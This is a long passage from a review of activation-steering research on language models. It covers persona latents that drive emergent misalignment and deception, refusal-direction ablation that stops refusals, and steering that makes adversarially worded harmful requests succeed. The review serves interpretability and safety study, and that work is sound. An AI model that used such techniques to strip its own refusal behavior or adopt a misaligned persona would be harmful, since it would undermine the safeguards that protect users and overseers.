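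In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for sparse autoencoder latents instead. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and, out of 2.1 million latents, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while the text stayed coherent. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

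Subtracting a latent's direction can push an activation well below its usual value, so it tests whether lowering the activation reduces the behavior, not whether the behavior requires the latent. The latents also controlled different misbehaviors. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single latent, which suggests that several contribute.

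The toxic persona can also be active without visible misbehavior. Its activity rose when 5% of the training data was harmful, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the main test.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. Fine-tuning had also suppressed features for the assistant's identity, which fits the idea that these models move away from the assistant persona as well as toward a villainous one.

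Removing a general trait may not remove the narrower behavior that produced it. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 training steps on correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. But by the end of the retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

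Fine-tuning a model on harmful data may also make it evil in a different way than prompting it to be evil does. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure the distance between each question and the harmful training data. The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Across four models, prompting without fine-tuning produced no consistent pattern, although in Olmo the two methods gave almost the same correlation. A persona vector for evil comes from prompts, so it may miss part of what fine-tuning changes.

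### Whether hallucination is a trait at all

Hallucination fits the three-head account less well than the other traits. In Qwen, Izawa and colleagues had to steer it at a different layer, through a different set of three heads, and it was the only trait whose vector clearly affected MMLU scores. It is also unclear what a direction for hallucination would represent, since a model can be cruel on purpose but may state a falsehood simply because it doesn't know the truth.

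The hallucination prompts tell the model to invent a plausible answer when it doesn't know, and the neutral prompts tell it to admit its limits. The vector could therefore represent inventing answers or not admitting ignorance.

To see how the second possibility would work, suppose a model's state has two coordinates, k and u. k is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model admits ignorance whenever u is at least 1, and otherwise gives an answer, which is right only if k is 1. When the model doesn't know the answer, an honest reply lies at (k, u) = (0, 2) and an invented one at (0, 0). The difference-in-means vector is therefore (0, −2), and adding it turns admissions of ignorance into inventions. But neither coordinate represents fabrication. The vector only lowers u, so it moves a question the model can answer from (1, 0) to (1, −2), where the answer is still right.

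In Kazei's study, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. Kazei searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder latents for markers of wrong answers and refusals. One latent for the opening words of a refusal was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. He found no latent that marked wrong answers, and those most associated with them tracked topic, phrasing and formatting.

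Kazei concluded that the model attempts an answer by default and produces a falsehood when the fact is missing. His steering results are consistent with this. He took 30 questions the model had declined to answer and pushed its activation away from refusal just before it began its response. A push about a third as long as the activation turned 53% of the refusals into wrong answers, and a push four times as strong turned 77%. The weaker push left all correct answers correct, and the stronger push left 93% of them correct.

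The failure to find a marker is weaker evidence than the steering, because Kazei searched only one set of latents at one layer, and they captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Wrong answers could have a marker at another layer or in the variation that the latents did not capture.

The studies also mean different things by hallucination.

| Study | What counts as hallucination | What the measure leaves unclear |
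|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | Invented details or false confidence in open-ended answers, as scored by a judge model | Whether the judge recognizes a plausible error |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers about events after the model's training data ends | Whether the model also makes up older facts |
| Kazei | Wrong answers to short factual questions | Whether the model was bluffing or had learned something false |

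The persona vector has the broadest target, since it covers tone and confidence as well as accuracy. If a model misremembers a date in a plain sentence, Kazei would count the answer as wrong, but Izawa and colleagues' judge might give it a low hallucination score. So finding a vector for confident invention is consistent with finding no marker for wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o made up more answers about events it couldn't know of when they added the toxic persona latent, a deception latent or a latent for descriptions of crimes. So several directions can raise fabrication, and at least some of them represent a kind of character or story rather than missing knowledge.

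The default may also differ between models. Kazei cites work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the models declined to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed that default. In such a model, a vector could increase fabrication by activating those features for unknown names.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by finding the direction for admitting ignorance and holding the activations' component along it at its normal value while adding the hallucination vector. If the model stopped inventing answers, the vector would be working mainly by suppressing admissions of ignorance. Otherwise, it would have to be acting through something else, such as false familiarity or a character who bluffs.

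## Side effects of steering as evidence of entanglement

In the trait experiments, only the hallucination vector clearly lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Such a side effect could come from entanglement, which is what researchers call it when a behavior and other abilities share one representation. If refusal and arithmetic were entangled, removing the representation behind refusal would also damage arithmetic. But steering can also harm abilities that aren't entangled with the target behavior, so a side effect alone doesn't show that the direction carries more than that behavior.

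### Three causes of harm

Suppose a model refuses when x₁ is at least 2 and solves math problems when x₂ is at least 1.5. It writes nonsense if x₁ falls below −1, which never happens in ordinary use. A math problem gives the activation (0, 2), so the model solves it. Ablating the true refusal direction, (1, 0), leaves this activation unchanged.

| Cause of harm | What the researcher does | Math problem afterward | Why the model fails |
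|---|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | Ablates (0.8, 0.6), because the harmful examples also had a high x₂ | (−0.96, 1.28) | x₂ is too low |
| Activation outside its normal range | Subtracts (4, 0) | (−4, 2) | x₁ is below −1 |
| Shared representation | Ablates (1, 0) in a second model, where math problems give (1, 2) and also need x₁ to be at least 1 | (0, 2) | x₁ is too low |

Only the last row shows entanglement, because any method of removing x₁ would also impair the math. A better estimate of the direction would prevent the first failure, and a gentler intervention would prevent the second.

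A lack of measured harm is also ambiguous, because the tests may not use the ability that shares the direction, or other components may compensate for the damage.

### What refusal ablation costs

Arditi and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks before and after ablating the refusal direction. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. ARC consists of science questions, and GSM8K consists of math word problems.

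| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, most score changes in the 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost a little over a point on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

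This is fairly good evidence that the direction is selective, though the selection procedure had already excluded candidates with large side effects on harmless requests. The researchers also ran these tests without the chat format in which the models normally refuse, so they could have missed damage that appears only in conversation.

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. In every family, the smallest model lost more than the largest. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss. When they asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the model replied that no conclusive evidence supports this. After they ablated the direction, it offered reasons why governments might hide the truth.

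Correcting a loaded question and refusing a harmful one may therefore use the same representation, which would be entanglement. But we could also count the correction as a mild refusal. The ablation would then have removed part of its target, and the lower score wouldn't be a side effect.

Some of the loss came from how the direction was estimated. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference-in-means direction with their optimized directions in seven models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. On average, the optimized directions cut the loss by 40%, with reductions ranging from 10% in Qwen2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen2.5 14B. So the difference-in-means direction contains something the model uses to answer truthfully, and researchers can stop refusals without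 removing it.

The optimized directions still lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points. These drops are better read as upper limits on the harm from entanglement than as measurements of it, because the optimization penalized changes to the models' answers to ordinary harmless instructions but did not specifically protect their answers to questions like those in TruthfulQA. A direction optimized to protect those answers as well might reduce the scores less.

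The size of the side effects also depends on the method of intervention. Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals in two ways: by ablating the direction at every layer and by subtracting the vector at one layer. In Llama-3 8B, both methods left stock refusal phrases in only 1% of replies to harmful requests. But the model's prediction error on its own answers to harmless instructions rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Across the 13 models, ablation raised this error by 3% to 36%, while subtraction increased it roughly twofold to nearly fourfold.

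The researchers explain the gap by noting that activations on harmless requests already extend only a short way along the refusal direction. Subtracting the full vector therefore pushes them far below their normal range, while ablation makes a smaller change by setting the component along that direction to zero. Both methods use the same vector, so most of the extra damage from subtraction must come from how the researchers applied it.

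### Steering a style or asking for it

Refusal ablation has relatively mild side effects. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured far larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The tool takes a description of a behavior, generates examples with and without that behavior, finds sparse autoencoder latents that distinguish them, and sets those latents to new values.

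The researchers steered two Llama models toward 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while the models reasoned in writing about 171 MMLU questions. For comparison, they asked for the same styles in the prompt. Another model scored the style and coherence of each answer out of 5.

| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No style requested | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
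| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No style requested | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the style. Steering the smaller model to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive left its accuracy at about 61%. Steering it to be emotional or humorous lowered accuracy to about 33%, and steering it to be educational lowered it to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Steering the larger model to be motivational lowered its accuracy to 36%.

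Humor may be no more entangled with factual knowledge than diplomacy is. The models' answers to exam questions were already diplomatic but contained almost no humor or emotion. Steering toward humor or emotion had much more to change, so it may have disturbed the activations more.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the steering mechanism, because prompting for the same styles did not reduce accuracy. But prompting is a limited control here, because it changed the style scores by only 0.2 points in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one. The comparison is therefore partly between a large change in style and a small one.

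The results from combining the two methods are more convincing. In the smaller model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer strengthened the style and raised accuracy from 46.3% to 52.9%. If the style itself were interfering with the model's reasoning, accuracy should have fallen further.

Much of the harm seems to come from the model losing its ability to write coherently. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent ones 70% to 90%. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong when the model failed to mark its choice, so a formatting error could be mistaken for lost knowledge. Earlier, strong trait vectors had ruined long answers but barely changed MMLU scores. The damage probably showed up on MMLU this time because the model wrote out its reasoning.

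### Damage that ordinary tests miss

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried to cap the side effects of steering in advance. For seven behaviors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj looked for the steering strength that most affected the behavior while keeping the estimated loss on each of three multiple-choice tests within a fixed limit. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

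With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and sign (steering up or down) had no usable setting. Of the other 24, only 9 both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed. Some of the failures at the strictest limit may be due to small samples, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

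The settings chosen under the 3-point limit still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 10.2 points. This average is uncertain because each measurement used only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop. But it suggests that limiting the loss on three multiple-choice tests doesn't protect an ability that requires the model to write out several steps.

An intervention can also pass tests of general ability but damage behavior closely related to its target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the intervention preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behavior, and robustness specificity means that it still does so under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

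One study used five methods to steer four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Steering generally left general abilities intact, though one method lowered a Qwen model's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. The models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests. But when harmful requests were worded adversarially, the share of safe replies fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. With a difference-in-means vector in Llama 8B, for example, it fell from 55% to 27%, compared with a drop from 97% to 93% for plainly worded requests.

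Robustness fell even though the researchers built the vectors partly from examples of proper refusals. One method also removed the vector's overlap with a direction for proper refusal, and robustness still fell by 9 to 25 points.

Steering models to trust a supplied document over their own memory produced a similar pattern. The models could still answer from memory when they had no document, but irrelevant or misleading text was more likely to make them answer incorrectly.

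Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss of robustness to overlap in the activations. In one layer of a Qwen model, the activations for adversarially worded requests were close to those for harmless ones, so steering toward answering harmless requests affected both. Their plot shows only the two dimensions with the most variation, and other dimensions might separate the groups better.

How far a request scores above the refusal threshold may matter as much. Suppose a model refuses when x₁ is at least 2. A plainly harmful request scores 5, a disguised harmful request scores 2.5, and a harmless request that sounds dangerous scores 2.4. Subtracting 1 lowers the scores to 4, 1.5 and 1.4. The model still refuses the plainly harmful request and now answers the harmless one, as intended, but it also answers the disguised harmful request.

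Here the direction is exactly right and the push is small, so the side effect doesn't come from a poor estimate or an abnormal activation. Over-refusal and the refusal of disguised requests depend on the same number, so these two forms of one behavior are entangled. A test of unrelated abilities, such as MMLU, can't detect this.

### Unrelated vectors that weaken refusal

Steering toward a concept unrelated to safety can also make a model refuse less. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added latents for harmless concepts to Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered model refused every harmful request in their test, but with the latents added it gave harmful answers about 5% of the time on average. Random vectors had about the same effect. Steering at the strength they used lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1%.

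Random vectors and the latents reduce refusals similarly, so the drop in refusals is no evidence that any particular concept shares a representation with refusal. Without this comparison, the results for the latents might suggest that refusal is entangled with hundreds of ordinary concepts. The vectors were also long, at three quarters of the length of a typical activation, so they could well have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

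The 30 latents that weakened refusal most had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the refusal direction, so simple overlap with that direction doesn't explain the effect either. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering interferes with the nonlinear computation that leads to refusal.

This means that refusal depends on more than the direction that controls it, though it may still work through that direction. In the network with fifty detectors, a disturbance with no component along the refusal direction could silence enough detectors to stop a refusal. To test whether this happens in Llama, researchers could add an unrelated vector and measure how far the activations extend along the refusal direction in later layers.

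Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for some traits, such as sycophancy, made models refuse fewer harmful requests, while vectors for other traits made them refuse more. Under one set of test conditions, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects in five of six models, but almost none in the smallest.

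Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction before adding the vector. In the five larger models, this typically reduced the effect on refusal by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. Alternatively, some other property of the vectors that accompanies similarity to the refusal direction may cause most of the harm. In any case, the strong correlation between overlap and harm was a poor guide to how much of the harm the overlap causes directly.

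Raj tested the same idea for other behaviors by steering one and measuring another, 1,176 times. The similarity between two behaviors' vectors weakly predicted whether steering one would raise or lower the other (correlation 0.29), but barely predicted the size of the change (correlation 0.04).

Some of these side effects can come from the examples used to build a vector. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studied vectors that make models more compliant. The original examples contained no refusals, so they didn't show the difference between answering harmless requests and answering everything. Building the vector from a mixture of answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones weakened its side effect on safety, and the steered model still refused only 1% of harmless requests, compared with 2% before steering. Goyal and Daumé's results show that adding refusals to the examples doesn't always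 solve the problem.

### Controls that separate the causes

Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much damage comes from length alone. If they do as much damage as the steering vector, the damage isn't specific to its direction. If they do much less, the cause could be entanglement or a poor estimate of the direction. To tell which, researchers need to compare several estimates of the same direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did.

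Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, because it may be far more sensitive to some directions than others. Raj therefore also adjusted the length of random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 percentage points, while the random ones had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the change in behavior isn't a by-product of general disruption. But Raj used these controls only to explain the change in behavior, so the lost math accuracy could still come from any of the three causes.

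Comparing ablation with addition helps to identify harm from abnormal activations, provided that both change the behavior equally, as they did for refusal.

A dose curve shows how harm grows with steering strength. Harm that begins at small doses and rises with the behavior suggests a shared representation or a poorly estimated direction, while harm that appears only at large doses suggests that the activations have left their normal range. The curves can mislead, since a shared ability may also fail suddenly at a threshold. In Raj's experiments, the model's errors in predicting ordinary text closely tracked steering strength, which fits all three causes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that ability is lost because activations leave their normal range, but a dose curve alone cannot establish this.

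Measuring directly whether steered activations leave the normal range is therefore better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares steered activations with the distribution of unsteered ones, and favors interventions that act only when an activation crosses a limit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) proposes moving steered activations back toward normal ones while preserving their meaning. If this restores fluency and the steered behavior remains, the abnormal activations probably caused the loss of fluency.

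Researchers can also keep the direction fixed and change only how they apply it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) does this by preserving the activation's length and avoiding changes that are likely to harm other abilities. It reports a better trade-off between steering and those abilities, which suggests that some of the usual side effects come from how the direction is applied.

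Matched prompting tests whether the behavior itself hurts performance on the task. A model told to answer in one word may do worse at math even without steering, because it can't show its work. For the test to work, the prompt has to produce as much of the behavior as the steering vector does, which it didn't in the comparison with Auto Steer.

| Study | Controls that help explain the harm | What remains unclear |
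|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Ablation compared with subtraction | Whether the TruthfulQA loss reflects sharing |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Two estimates of the refusal direction | How much a still better direction would cost |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Prompting, but with weaker effects on style | Whether the latents were poorly chosen or pushed too far |
| Goyal and Daumé | Five steering methods, examples of proper refusal | Whether random vectors would weaken robustness as much |
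| Li and colleagues | Several strengths, vectors without their refusal component | What causes most of the remaining effect |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Random vectors, several strengths | Whether the refusal signal weakens in later layers |
| Raj | Several strengths | Whether equally disruptive random vectors would harm math as much |

No study in the table applies all of these controls to the same side effect. The drop in TruthfulQA scores is the best candidate for entanglement between refusal and another ability, because it appeared in every model that Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al. tested and persisted with the optimized directions. The case would be much stronger with tests of random directions and of a direction optimized to preserve TruthfulQA performance.

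## Behaviors and inputs that steer poorly

Refusal may be unusually easy to steer. Refusals open with a few stock phrases, and models distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that steers refusal in all 13 models they tested. For many other behaviors, a steering vector has little effect, or it pushes the model the wrong way on a large share of inputs.

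### Averages that hide reversed effects

The first studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They applied the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets, most of them about personas, in Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that matched the behavior and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They defined steerability as the slope of this difference against the vector's strength.

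Steerability varied widely within every dataset. It was negative for some inputs, meaning that adding the vector made the behavior less likely. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the inputs. The average change can still be positive in such cases. For example, if a vector raises the difference by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 2 on four others, the average change is +1.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter marked the matching answer, so the vectors shouldn't have favored A or B. Yet some vectors worked much better when the matching answer was A, and others when it was B. So a vector's success can depend on a detail unrelated to the behavior.

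The same datasets tended to steer well in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The two models may represent the same behaviors clearly, or some datasets may be poor examples of the behavior they are meant to show.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Most vectors that had worked before still worked, though less well on average. They transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people often use steering to get behavior a model doesn't normally show.

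### How well the examples agree

Braun looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations behind each vector, using 36 datasets from the same collection and Llama 2 7B. For question i, let dᵢ be the activation on the matching answer minus the activation on the other answer. The steering vector r is the average of these differences. Directional agreement measures how closely the individual differences align with it:

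agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, r)

Suppose the first coordinate represents the behavior and the second represents the answer letter. If the difference is (3, 1) when the matching answer is A and (3, −1) when it is B, the average is (3, 0) and the agreement is about 0.95. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the agreement is only about 0.32. Both averages point in the same direction, but the second describes its examples poorly.

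Separability measures how little the two classes overlap along r:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along r, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.25, d′ is 8 and the classes barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1 and, assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 31% of the activations without the behavior lie on the wrong side of the midpoint.

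Datasets with higher agreement or separability had larger steering effects and a smaller share of inputs on which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect. That share ranged from 3% to 50%.

Part of the link with effect size comes from the method itself. When the differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter. In the example, its length falls from 3 to 1. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so inconsistent examples also led to a smaller change in the activations. Length is less likely to explain the reversals, since shortening a vector doesn't change its direction.

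High agreement among the differences doesn't guarantee better steering, either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors. Vectors for the same dataset had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no type of prompt clearly worked best. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the differences agree more closely without making steering more reliable. An instruction repeated in every prompt can make the differences more alike without isolating the behavior any better.

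Braun concluded that some behaviors steer poorly because of how the model represents them, and that better training prompts can't fix this. But all seven types of prompt used the same questions and answers, so a badly designed dataset would have worsened steering for all of them.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested similar measures on six newer models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Depending on the model, steerability had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement and 0.69 to 0.82 with separation. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the class averages by the spread of the activations in all directions, not just along the steering vector.

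They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behavior. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.9 with how well the difference-in-means vector recovered that direction. A low score could therefore mean that the vector is a poor estimate, even if the behavior has a clean direction.

### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviors of different kinds in Llama 3.1 8B. They built trait vectors and tested steering against a prompt that told the model what to be. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behavior on a scale from 0 to 100.

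| Kind of behavior | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak propose that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge. On this view, a vector can make the model more neurotic, but a "Marie Curie vector" doesn't bring up the facts of her life.

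This is plausible for public figures. The model has enough information about them to score 89.1 when prompted but, as with truthful answers, a fixed vector can't supply a different fact for each question.

Other results don't fit the divide as well. Steering worked for double spacing but often failed for capital letters, although neither requires any facts. Among the misalignment behaviors, steering beat prompting by more than 60 points for hallucination but did worse than prompting for psychopathy. The ranking of the groups also seems to depend on steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, persona archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table.

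The scores may also make the personality vectors look more effective than they are, because they don't subtract the unsteered model's scores, and a chat assistant may seem agreeable or conscientious without any steering. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, which might have suited some behaviors better than others. Steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones.

In a larger study, *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts, and counted a reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Steering worked worst for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, which need the least knowledge. Their success rate was 7% to 15%, depending on the model and type of vector, compared with 13% to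 30% for features such as asking a clarifying question and 13% to 27% for personas, topics and overall framing.

These rates are low partly because they average over all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong. They don't mean that most of the concepts are impossible to steer.

### Predicting success

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to predict which concepts steering would work for. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the activation at an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would predict if it stopped there. Billa measured how often this gave the right word for each of 24 simple concepts. In five models, a concept's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. For individual concepts, steering also tended to work best at the layers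 with higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92.

In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on factual and word tasks stayed at zero through the first 16 of 26 layers. Adding a vector for "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in Paris. A fixed vector can therefore change a factual answer, though only by pushing the model toward one particular word.

Some of the correlation comes from concepts for which both accuracy and steering effect are near zero. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in larger ones. The predictor and the outcome also concern the same next word, so we would expect them to be related. The method is harder to apply to a behavior such as sycophancy, which has no single correct word.

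Bas and Novak found essentially no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the distance between the average activations of the positive and negative examples. This doesn't contradict the results on separability, because their measure ignored how widely the examples were spread. Two classes can overlap even when their averages are far apart.

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the first few tokens of the model's reply to predict whether the steering vector would be too weak, successful or too strong. They compared these activations with those the same text produced without steering. For difference-in-means vectors, the classifier's average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones. Successes were the hardest to recognize, and the classifier mistook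 20% to 37% of them for cases where the vector was too weak.

A search that used the classifier to choose which strengths to try found about 98% of the successes of an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as much text.

### What a failure to steer shows

A behavior can be hard to steer without being spread across the model, as the study of plus and minus signs showed. Steering can fail for several other reasons.

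A behavior may steer poorly because the experimenter used the wrong settings. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They searched over layers and strengths for each concept and scored the steered answers. Some concepts steered well across many settings, while others did so only within a narrow range. A study that uses one layer and strength for every concept would wrongly count some of the narrow-range concepts as unsteerable.

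Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement among examples at the end of the prompt took about 40% fewer trials to get within 5% of the best result.

A poor search for settings doesn't explain every failure, though. Robertson and colleagues also measured how much each concept's direction changed from one question to another. Concepts whose direction changed more had lower scores even at the best settings found, with a correlation of −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores. The choice of layer may also matter less in multiple-choice tests, since Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that nearly the same layer worked best for many datasets.

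Rarity does not seem to be the main obstacle either. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tried to elicit behaviors, such as profanity, that a small Qwen model showed in anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 replies. Whether steering failed depended more on the behavior than on how rare it was.

Steering can also fail on a perfectly localized behavior because its representation is nonlinear. Suppose a single component computes |x|, and the model shows the behavior when the result is at least 2. Half of the inputs that trigger the behavior lie at x = 3 and half at x = −3, while all other inputs lie at 0. The difference in means between the inputs that trigger the behavior and those that don't is 0, so the usual method finds no direction. Adding 3 to x makes the behavior appear on inputs at 0 but disappear on inputs at −3.

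It is hard to tell from the activations alone whether a real failure is of this kind. In Braun's less steerable datasets, the classes overlapped along the difference-in-means direction, but other linear classifiers separated them almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that a better direction was available, because Braun trained and checked these classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, which had 4,096 dimensions each. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any set of 1,000 points, even if the labels are random.

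To show that a behavior is spread out, researchers would need to intervene on components and find, for example, that no small set of heads or neurons can produce it.

### How successful cases distort the picture

The best-known steering results concern behaviors that steer well, which can make steering look more general than it is. If 30 out of 100 behaviors steered well, and researchers published 90% of their successes but only 20% of their failures, the literature would contain 27 successes and 14 failures. About two thirds of published behaviors would steer well, compared with 30% of all behaviors. Nobody knows the real figures, because unpublished failures usually leave no record.

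Choices within a study can have a similar effect. Researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best combination. Testing that combination on new inputs, as Arditi and colleagues did, guards against a lucky result on the original inputs, but it doesn't show how often the same search would fail for other behaviors.

Surveys give a fairer picture of how many behaviors are steerable if they choose behaviors before knowing how well they steer. Tan and colleagues, for example, picked their persona datasets at random from each category. But surveys that use the same layer or strength for every behavior can underestimate the share that is steerable, so the true share may lie somewhere between their estimates and the impression left by studies of behaviors already known to steer well.

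The same selection affects research on localization. Researchers need a working vector before they can trace its effects through a model, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal. This method finds steering circuits only for behaviors that already have a usable direction, so those circuits are poor evidence of how localized other behaviors are.
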